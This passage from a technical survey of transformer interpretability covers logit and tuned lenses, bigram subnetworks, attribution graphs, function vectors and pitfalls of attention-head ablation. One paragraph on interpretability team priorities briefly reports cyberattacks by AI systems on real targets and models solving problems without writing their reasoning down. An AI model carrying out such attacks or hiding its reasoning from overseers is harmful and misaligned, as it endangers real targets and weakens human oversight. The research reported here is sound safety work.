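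The logit lens is closely related to direct logit attribution, which splits the final logits into one contribution per component. If we ignore normalisation, the lens reading after a layer is the running total of all contributions so far. Suppose a three-layer model has to complete "The Colosseum is in the city of", and we track the logit of "Rome" minus that of "the":

| Part of the model | Direct contribution | Lens reading afterwards |
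|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −2 | −2 |
| Layer 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Layer 2 | +1 | −2 |
| Layer 3 | +5 | +3 |

The lens shows "the" ahead until the last layer, and attribution assigns most of the credit to layer 3. But layer 1 may have already retrieved the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome and written it in directions that have no effect on the logits, where layer 3 then read it. Both methods would miss this. Attribution can also overstate the effect of individual heads. If a later head erases what an earlier one wrote, the earlier head may get a contribution of +4 and the later one −4, which look like strong opposing influences even though they cancel out.

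The lens has a further weakness in early layers, where states may represent information in different directions from the final layer. A later version, the tuned lens, therefore adds a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U\big).$$

Researchers train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the reading and the model's final prediction, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

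### Frequent tokens first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, four models released between 2019 and 2024. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top-ranked next token after every layer. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of this text. In Pythia-6.9B, these ten tokens ranked first in more than 75% of cases after layer 1, but in only about a third after the last layer. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent rose from about 10% of top predictions to roughly 40%. The other models followed a similar pattern.

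Later layers changed most of the early predictions. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, almost 80% of the very frequent tokens and nearly all the rare tokens that ranked first after layer 1 no longer ranked first after the final layer. For Pythia, these figures imply that about 15% of all final predictions were very frequent tokens that had already ranked first after layer 1.

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which the eventual prediction reached the top rank. Both models in this table have 32 layers:

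| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | about 20 | about 20 |
| Fact with a one-token answer | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | 25 | 25 |

Within a longer answer, later tokens appeared at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, the average layer was 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. This is unsurprising for an answer like "New York City", since "City" is an easy continuation of "New York". It is harder to explain why the first token of a longer answer appeared at a deeper layer than a one-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may also have to anticipate the rest of the answer, but the difference disappeared when they looked at facts the models got wrong.

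The early preference for frequent tokens depends heavily on the choice of lens. With the plain logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure to decode early states and to the tens of thousands of rare tokens in the vocabulary. But the tuned lens could produce the preference for frequent tokens by itself. If an early state contained no useful information, the best output a tuned lens could learn would be the average of the model's final predictions. The same very common token would then rank first every time, even if the model predicted it in only a few percent of cases.

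Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for such a bias. In the first, the average probability that the lens gave to each token matched the final layer's average, but a lens with no information would also pass this test. In the second, more informative check, they trained a new lens in which the token "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers.

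Chang and Bergen (2025) found in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a linear map applied to the input embeddings, before any layer had run, could imitate a bigram model, which predicts each token from the current one alone. For Pythia 1B, the map's losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.94 with the bigram model's. This is a different reason for caution, because a tuned lens is also a linear map and may compute a prediction that the model itself never makes at that point. The safest conclusion is that early states contain little to support a prediction more specific than a common token. It remains unclear whether the model in any sense guesses "the" and then changes its prediction.

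Newer lenses try to avoid this problem. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives, averaged over many positions, that describe how a small change in an intermediate state affects later states. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that sorts the states into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but they present the work as preliminary.

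### Few-shot answers in two phases

Gupta and colleagues also gave the models prompts with four demonstrations, followed by either an exam question with options A to D or a film review to label as positive or negative. In the first half of the layers, the permitted answers rose to the top ranks. In the second half, their order changed until one settled in first place. For reviews, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer, whatever the right answer was.

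Gupta and colleagues tested the first phase with activation patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. At the last position of an exam question, they replaced the state after one layer with the state from the same layer of a film-review prompt. When they replaced it after an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they replaced it past the middle layers, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The state at this position therefore determines the set of possible answers from about the middle of the model onwards. The experiment gives less support to the claim that later layers choose between the options, because they only counted which set the answer belonged to, and the inserted state might already have contained the choice between "positive" and "negative".

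In Llama3-8B, the tuned lens showed the change at a later layer than patching did. The lens ranked "neutral" and lower-case letters among the top tokens, although neither was a permitted answer.

### A bigram model within the model

The frequent tokens of the early layers suggest that simple statistics are available almost immediately. Chang and Bergen looked for the weights responsible. They gave every weight outside the embeddings and normalisation a number between 0 and 1, and multiplied the weight by it. They then trained only these numbers, which together form a mask $M$, to minimise

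$$\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\, P_{\text{masked}}\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}.$$

The first term is small when the masked model predicts like a bigram model. The fraction in the second term is the average value of the mask, so a larger $\lambda$ removes more weights. During training, a schedule pushed each mask value towards 0 or 1. The weights whose mask value is 1 at the end form the bigram subnetwork.

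The subnetworks were very small. The correlations in this table are between a model's losses on individual tokens and those of a bigram model:

| Model | Weights kept | Share of weights | Correlation, subnetwork | Correlation, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
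| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.95 | 0.58 |

The correlations rose slightly with more weights, but levelled off at about 10 million weights regardless of the model's size. These weights were most concentrated in the first MLP. In a model with no layers, the embedding and unembedding matrices alone have to hold the bigram statistics, but in Pythia 1B those two matrices alone reached a correlation of only 0.63.

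The first layer also changes what the residual stream represents. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's states to the input embeddings and to the final states, and measured how far the maps rotated them. In GPT-2 large, the typical angle to the final states fell from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees in the first layer, while the angle to the input embeddings rose from 0 to 56.2 degrees. After one layer, the stream already has more in common with the next token than with the current one. The bigram subnetworks reproduced much of this change, while random subnetworks of the same size reproduced much less of it.

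A search of this kind can succeed even in untrained layers if it has enough weights to choose from. When Chang and Bergen kept Pythia 1B's trained embeddings but gave every layer random weights, they could still find a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.99, so finding a subnetwork is weak evidence that the trained model uses it. Removing the subnetwork is a better test. When they set the weights of the trained model's subnetwork to zero, the model's loss rose about as much as when they removed a slightly larger set of weights chosen to preserve the full model's predictions. Removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect.

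Removing the subnetwork damaged far more than bigram predictions, however, and left the models repeating a single frequent token. If the subnetwork only supplied bigram predictions, one might expect predictions that depend on earlier text to survive its removal. More probably, later layers rely on the first layer's transformation for all their computations.

### What feed-forward layers add

An MLP adds information stored in its weights. Its output is a sum over its neurons:

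$$m = \sum_i a_i\, w_i.$$

The activation $a_i$ depends on the current state, while $w_i$ is a fixed vector, the neuron's row in $W_{out}$. Multiplying $w_i$ by the unembedding shows which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses, so direct logit attribution also works for single neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts. One is a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name, but the neuron's effect on the output is the same in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

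Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A fact therefore seems to be stored in many places, each of which can be partly understood by itself.

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can go. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can explain them. In a model with mixture-of-experts layers, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applying the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So an explanation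 of a single prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is easy to describe.

### Attribution graphs

Direct attribution shows which components wrote to the logits, but not why they were active. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace the prediction further back. The method replaces the MLPs with a transcoder whose features can each read from one layer and write to all later ones. Researchers run a prompt, then fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values from that run. With these fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from the embeddings and earlier features, plus an error term for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each arrow in the graph represents one of these contributions. The researchers keep the strongest arrows and group similar features.

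Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the correct answer, "Austin", completes. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". A weaker route leads directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the main route, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it used the intermediate step through Texas.

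The method misses a lot. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they captured only a small part of the mechanism. In a companion study of a smaller, 18-layer model, a version of the model built entirely from features, without error terms to correct it, chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

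Fixing the attention weights leaves another gap. The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last position, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting the attention score itself. Apart from scaling and errors, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

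$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\;(d_a W_Q)\cdot(d_b W_K),$$

where $f_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$ at position $i$ and $d_a$ is its direction in the residual stream. Each term says how much one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position contribute to the match.

### Induction on features

This formula lets us check whether induction heads in large models match exact tokens or something more abstract. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining attention heads on a wide range of text and uses it on Claude Haiku 3.5. The paper reports induction heads throughout the model, with those in early layers often copying literally and those in the middle layers matching more loosely.

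In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", one of the looser heads attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". A literal induction head couldn't do this, because "gleam" had not occurred before. The strongest term in the attention score pairs a feature for a certain vowel sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break that follows such a sound. This is the label mechanism of the two-layer models, except that the label carries a sound instead of a token. The head then attends to a line break and promotes a line break, which is ordinary copying. Luger and colleagues found similar heads that match words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists.

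Such matching lets an induction head find more matches in the context, but at least in the poetry head, it doesn't widen the range of tokens the head can produce. Given the prompt about Greece, China and Egypt, a head of this type would still promote "Athens" or "Beijing", and other components would have to supply "Cairo".

HeadVis also shows that a narrow test can be misleading. An earlier study had identified a head that helps the model keep track of line width. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the same head also connects the parts of long words that the tokeniser has split, and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Its attention between the two tokens of a year is strong only for the years 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from any of the examples.

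A different head had seemed to specialise in selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest activations on ordinary text involved such questions. It appears to have a more general role, finding and copying content that earlier layers have marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think this is a single behaviour but could not describe it precisely enough to test.

A third head was hard to interpret even after a successful experiment. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, for example, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from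 the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention weight dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. The token at a position may therefore not show what information a head is using there.

Other researchers can now look for such cases themselves. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version of HeadVis that covers more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

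Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats a complete account of these mechanisms as its main goal. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a shift towards work that could help AI safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Safety researchers already need interpretability to understand and detect misaligned behaviour. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, have also made it necessary to find out why a model acted as it did. Nanda, Engels and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

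### Stored statistics and context

Bigram statistics explain much of the variation in how well a model predicts different tokens, though less of it in larger models. The correlation between a model's losses and those of a bigram model is 0.74 for Pythia 70M and 0.63 for Pythia 1B. Squaring these values gives the share of variation the two have in common, which falls from 54% to 40%. These shares probably overstate the role of bigrams, because some tokens are hard for any predictor.

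Function words and the later parts of familiar names are the clearest candidates for predictions that come from stored statistics, and they become readable in early layers. Repeated phrases and rhymes depend most on the prompt, since the model has to find their continuation there. Factual answers need both stored information and the prompt. "Austin" is not in the prompt, so it must come from the weights, but the model retrieves it only because attention has combined information about Dallas and about capitals. Another prompt ending in "is" would lead to a different city.

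Readings from intermediate layers alone cannot show which of these sources produced a given token. If "the" ranks first after layer 1 and again after the last layer, the model may have kept the early result, or later layers may have computed it again from the context. A token's rank also does not show how much it matters to the final prediction. When Lincroft and colleagues moved the layer-20 state at "Tower" into a prompt about the Colosseum, the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris", although "France" had ranked first in the reading of that state.

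The same problem applies to attention. The experiments on the country head changed the text and measured where the head attended, which is good evidence of what the head responds to. But the prediction may not depend on this head, because another head might supply the same information or later layers might ignore this head's output. To test this, researchers have to change the head's output while keeping the text the same.

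## Removing and transplanting attention heads in trained models

Researchers can use ablation or activation patching to test whether a few-shot answer depends on a particular attention head. In 2023, two groups independently used patching to find compact representations of a task inside language models.

### Building a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began with an experiment on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it many few-shot prompts that asked for the opposite of a word, and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. They then added this average at the same place in a prompt that contained a new word and no demonstrations. The model produced the word's opposite in 24.3% of cases, so the average must have contained some information about the task.

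To isolate that information, they looked for the heads that supply it:

1. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token over many prompts that the model answered correctly.
2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", so that the demonstrations no longer showed the relation.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.
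4. They averaged these changes over prompts and tasks, picked the heads with the highest scores, and added up those heads' average outputs for one task.

The score of head $h$ and the function vector of task $t$ are therefore

$$S_h = \mathbb{E}_{t,\tilde p}\left[P(y \mid \tilde p,\ o_h := \bar o_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)\right], \qquad v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar o_h^{\,t}.$$

Here $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, $y$ its correct answer, $\bar o_h^{\,t}$ the head's average output on task $t$, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of selected heads. Suppose the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt above, and patching in one head's average output raises it to 0.16. The head's score on this prompt is then 0.06. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues selected 10 of the 448 heads. They used the same 10 for every task, but the heads' average outputs differ by task.

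To test a function vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. This table gives average accuracy on six tasks, one of which was to name a country's capital:

| Model | Shuffled prompt | With vector | No demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
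| Llama 2, 70 billion | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model answers correctly with ten unshuffled demonstrations, so the percentages measure how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector restores. Even shuffled demonstrations show that the answers are capitals, which helps explain why the model does much better with them than with none. The selection of heads also mattered, since the plain average of GPT-J's residual stream raised accuracy without demonstrations to only 9.5%.

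The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as *The word "x", means*, GPT-J gave the opposite of the word in 1.5% of cases without the vector for opposites and in 55.2% with it.

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) describes transplanting the whole residual stream at one position instead of the summed outputs of a few heads. If the task were to name a food's colour, the researchers would run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and save the state at the last arrow after a middle layer. They would then run it on "Corn →" alone and replace the state at the arrow with the saved one. The saved state can't contain the answer for corn, because corn wasn't in the first prompt. Across 18 tasks and several models, the transplant kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy. Without it, the models reached only 10–20% of few-shot accuracy.

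In another test, the inserted vector conflicted with the demonstrations. The demonstrations paired each list with its last item, a task the model normally got right 95% of the time. When Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for choosing the first item, the model gave the first item in 78% of cases, although later layers could still attend to the demonstrations. The answer to this task appears in the prompt, so these vectors can also work for extractive tasks.

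### How later layers use the vector

A function vector identifies the task but does not carry it out. Todd and colleagues found that its effect dropped sharply when they added it in late layers, which suggests that the layers after it must do further computation. Passing a vector through the unembedding often produced tokens from the set of possible answers, but a vector rebuilt from those tokens alone did not have the full effect. For the prompt ending in "Egypt:", the vector can supply the relation between a country and its capital, and other components must then retrieve "Cairo".

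*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this dependence in Gemma 2 2B with two artificial rules. Under one, the third item repeats the first (ABA), and under the other it repeats the second (ABB). Without demonstrations, adding a function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Adding random vectors of the same length reduced it to 0.5%. When the researchers added the function vector but also zeroed nine later heads that retrieve the answer, accuracy reached only 13% and 29%. They multiplied the function vector by 25 before adding it, so the experiment shows that the model can use such a signal but doesn't show that the signal is this strong in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

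### Which heads matter for which measure

The function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues selected attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, as an induction head would in the prompt about Greece, China and Egypt. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether function-vector heads are just induction heads by comparing the two in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

One study of 12 models ranked attention heads by prefix-matching score and by function-vector score, and took the top 2% of each ranking as the induction heads and the function-vector heads. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head was at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Function-vector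 heads were slightly deeper on average.

This correlation makes a simple ablation hard to interpret. When Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads by rank, removing either kind of head lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads lowered it further, but the difference shrank as they removed more heads, because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

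They therefore repeated the experiment, leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to measure accuracy, with ten demonstrations in each prompt. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and more so in larger models. The results held when they replaced a head's output with zeros, or with the output of another random head, instead of its average.

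The pattern reversed for the token-loss difference. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had not much more effect than removing random heads. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had the larger effect, although the gap shrank as models grew.

Differences in how much general damage each removal does would not explain why the order changes with the measure. However, the comparison slightly favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, so the same questions were not reused, but the function-vector heads were still tested on the kind of prompt used to select them.

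*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* finds the same division in an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters and in two related models that reuse layers. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount at each position after the first part of the text, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing at later positions.

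This helps to explain the reversal, because a constant increase in loss cancels out of the token-loss difference. Suppose removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at both position 50 and position 500, and removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 and 0.15. Only the second removal changes the token-loss difference, by 0.10 nats, although the first raises the loss more at both positions. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads remained more important for the loss itself. Induction heads' greater effect on the token-loss difference therefore doesn't mean that they matter more for predicting ordinary text.

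The models that reuse layers relied more on induction heads, both for few-shot answers and for predictions late in a text, so the balance between the two mechanisms depends partly on the model's architecture.

### Reconciling the earlier findings

These results explain most of the apparent conflict with the original claim that induction heads drive in-context learning. That claim was based on the token-loss difference. Later studies found that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, but they did not separate out the induction heads that also score highly as function-vector heads. The earlier focus on small models also contributed to the conflict, because in the smallest of the 12 models, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

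Individual heads can also change roles during training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked heads across eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models and found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

Their preferred explanation is that some heads learn induction first and later become function-vector heads. The layout of a few-shot prompt makes this plausible. A head that attends to whatever followed the earlier colons is already attending to the demonstrations' answers. To become a function-vector head, it might only have to change what it writes, from the answer itself to information about the relation. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so they can't all have developed this way.

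Alternatively, such heads may perform induction and another task at the same time, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, since function-vector heads without high induction scores still mattered in their ablations. Observing checkpoints can't settle the question, but intervening during training could test it. If induction is a stepping stone, preventing it should delay function-vector heads or stop them from forming.

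### A sum over demonstrations

A function vector averaged over many prompts does not show how the model combines the demonstrations in a single prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that the model forms a linear combination of the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea in several language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026).

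For each prompt with $n$ demonstrations, they added up the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last token to get a vector $v$. They then blocked the last token's attention to all demonstrations except one, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for that demonstration, and fitted

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i.$$

The weights $w_i$ depended on a demonstration's place in the prompt but were the same for every prompt in a batch. The reconstructed vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones and explained at least 87.5% of their variance on average. When Wang and colleagues added a reconstructed vector to a prompt without demonstrations, it had most of the effect of the real one.

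Part of this result follows from the design of attention. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so if the attention weights were fixed, it would split exactly into one part for each demonstration. The more informative finding is that a single set of weights works across different prompts, even though blocking attention to the other demonstrations changes how a head distributes its attention.

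The weights have to adapt when some demonstrations are more useful than others. If the task is to capitalise a word, the pair "Paris: Paris" is ambiguous because it also fits the rule of copying the word unchanged, while "london: London" fits only capitalisation. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous demonstrations for every unambiguous one, and varied their order so that position would not distort the comparison.

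Function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous demonstrations even when Wang and colleagues prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information. The preference was already present in the keys at the demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from unambiguous ones in other prompts, the preference disappeared and attention again depended mostly on position.

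When the demonstrations could attend to earlier ones, the preference became stronger. Wang and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 if the heads divide their attention equally and 0 if one demonstration gets all of it:

$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attention on demonstration $i$. With three demonstrations, changing the shares from equal to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 lowers $\hat H$ from 1 to 0.86. In the ambiguous prompts, the exchange between demonstrations lowered $\hat H$ by 0.08 to 0.15 on average. In ordinary prompts it stayed above 0.95, and with ten demonstrations, attention moved somewhat towards the earlier ones.

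This exchange could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing the information at those positions. To separate these effects, the researchers took queries and keys from a run with the exchange and values from a run without it, or the other way round. The changes in attention improved the vector more consistently, especially in ambiguous prompts, while the effect of the changed values varied. The shift in attention is consistent with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which a demonstration that fits two rules equally well doesn't favor either.

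### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Conclusions from ablation depend on the software removing what the researcher meant to remove. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program for GPT-2 and found a basic error. Each attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side and then multiplies them by an output matrix. The program zeroed one head's positions after this multiplication, when they already held a mixture of the heads' outputs.

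Removing an attention head means setting its output to zero before the output matrix mixes it with the outputs of other heads. Suppose a layer has two heads that produce the numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the output matrix turns them into $(u_1 + u_2,\ u_1 - u_2)$. Setting $u_1$ to zero removes the first head and gives $(u_2,\ -u_2)$. Setting the first output number to zero instead gives $(0,\ u_1 - u_2)$, which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

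Huang compared the correct and incorrect methods on all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2. The task was to complete sequences such as "pen cup foil door. pen cup foil" with the word that came next the first time. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057. The five heads that seemed most important with one method did not overlap with the five from the other, either in this model or in the smaller DistilGPT2. The error is easy to miss because the incorrect method also produces a plausible ranking.

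### Zeros, averages and other replacements

Even a correct ablation has to replace the removed head's output with something. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes this output as an average plus a part that varies with the input. Zeroing the output removes both, while replacing it with the average removes only the varying part. If later layers rely on the average as a constant, zeroing can cause damage unrelated to the task.

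How much it matters whether activations are replaced with zeros or with their averages depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on individual units. The resulting drops in performance correlated at between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. The average activations in those five models were close to zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same, whereas GPT-2's averages were often far from zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages.

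The choice of replacement values matters much more when researchers keep a few components and replace all the others. In one experiment in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model still made its original prediction in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they came from another input. Using zeros overstated how well the kept components worked alone, because it also removed components that had been counteracting the prediction.

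Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place different replacements on a common scale. They use pairs of prompts, one with a true statement and one with a false one. If a neuron has the activation $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second, replacing $a$ with the value $v$ corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

The dose is 1 if nothing changes, 0 halfway between the two prompts, and −1 if the neuron takes its value from the other prompt. If the neuron's activation is 4 on the original prompt and 2 on the other, zeroing it gives a dose of −3. This does more than remove information, because it pushes the neuron well past its value for the opposite answer.

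### Measures and controls

A poor measure can hide the effect of a correct ablation. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 got none of the arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy further. On the copying task, it was right 99.5% of the time, and its confidence could fall a long way before the correct word stopped being its top prediction. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which still changes in both cases. Low starting accuracy may also affect comparisons across model sizes, because if a small model's few-shot accuracy is already low, removing even an important head can't lower it much.

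Some of the heads with the largest measured effects may have ranked highest by chance, so Huang chose five heads using half of the copying prompts and measured their effect on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats. From the model's usual average of −0.83 nats, a drop of this size would lower the probability from about 44% to 29%. The average drop was 0.029 nats for sets of five random heads and 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. None of 1,000 random sets had an average effect as large as that of the selected heads.

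These controls show that the five heads are unusually important, but not that they are specialised for copying. Removing them also made arithmetic predictions worse. The extra damage to copying was only weakly distinguishable from the effect of removing random heads (p = 0.078), and less so in a larger run (p = 0.274). Three of the five are in the first layer, where standard induction heads can't form, so they may do early processing that many tasks need.

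### Compensation and opposition

*The Hydra Effect* reports that when researchers remove a whole layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that models also compensate, though imperfectly, for the removal of many individual heads in later layers.

When attention heads are removed, other heads can make up for much of the loss. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads in the smallest GPT-2 help the model predict "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the logit of the correct name is normally 2.57 higher than that of the other name, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum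 of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranking heads by how much their effect increases. Given one of the eight known backups and one other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the increase depends on which heads are removed.

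Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation of compensation. In their account, a later component already opposes the main signal in the intact model, and this opposition shrinks when researchers weaken the signal. They describe the contribution of a component as

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda,$$

where a negative $\gamma$ means that the component opposes the signal. In four language models, 68 of the 81 components they tested had a reliably non-zero slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative.

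This account could also explain backups that appear inactive. If $b = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, a component contributes nothing in the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$, but contributes 1 when the signal is gone and $\lambda = 0$. The component seems to switch on, although its response to the signal never changed. The rule may not explain every case. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed it, all with negative slopes.

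In the exclusion control, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads. Many of the heads they kept also have fairly high induction scores and might partly compensate for the removed ones. The experiment therefore shows that models can do few-shot tasks without the removed heads, but not that they can do them without induction.

Similar heads can also have opposing effects that cancel when the heads are removed together. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) studied prompts in which Pythia models had to infer a numerical rule from four demonstrations and label a new pair of numbers A or B. Among the heads that responded to the demonstrated labels, some supported the correct answer and others suppressed it. In the 410-million-parameter model, on one kind of rule, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the correct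 answer by 0.25 nats and removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups had almost no net effect, which on its own would have suggested that the heads were irrelevant.

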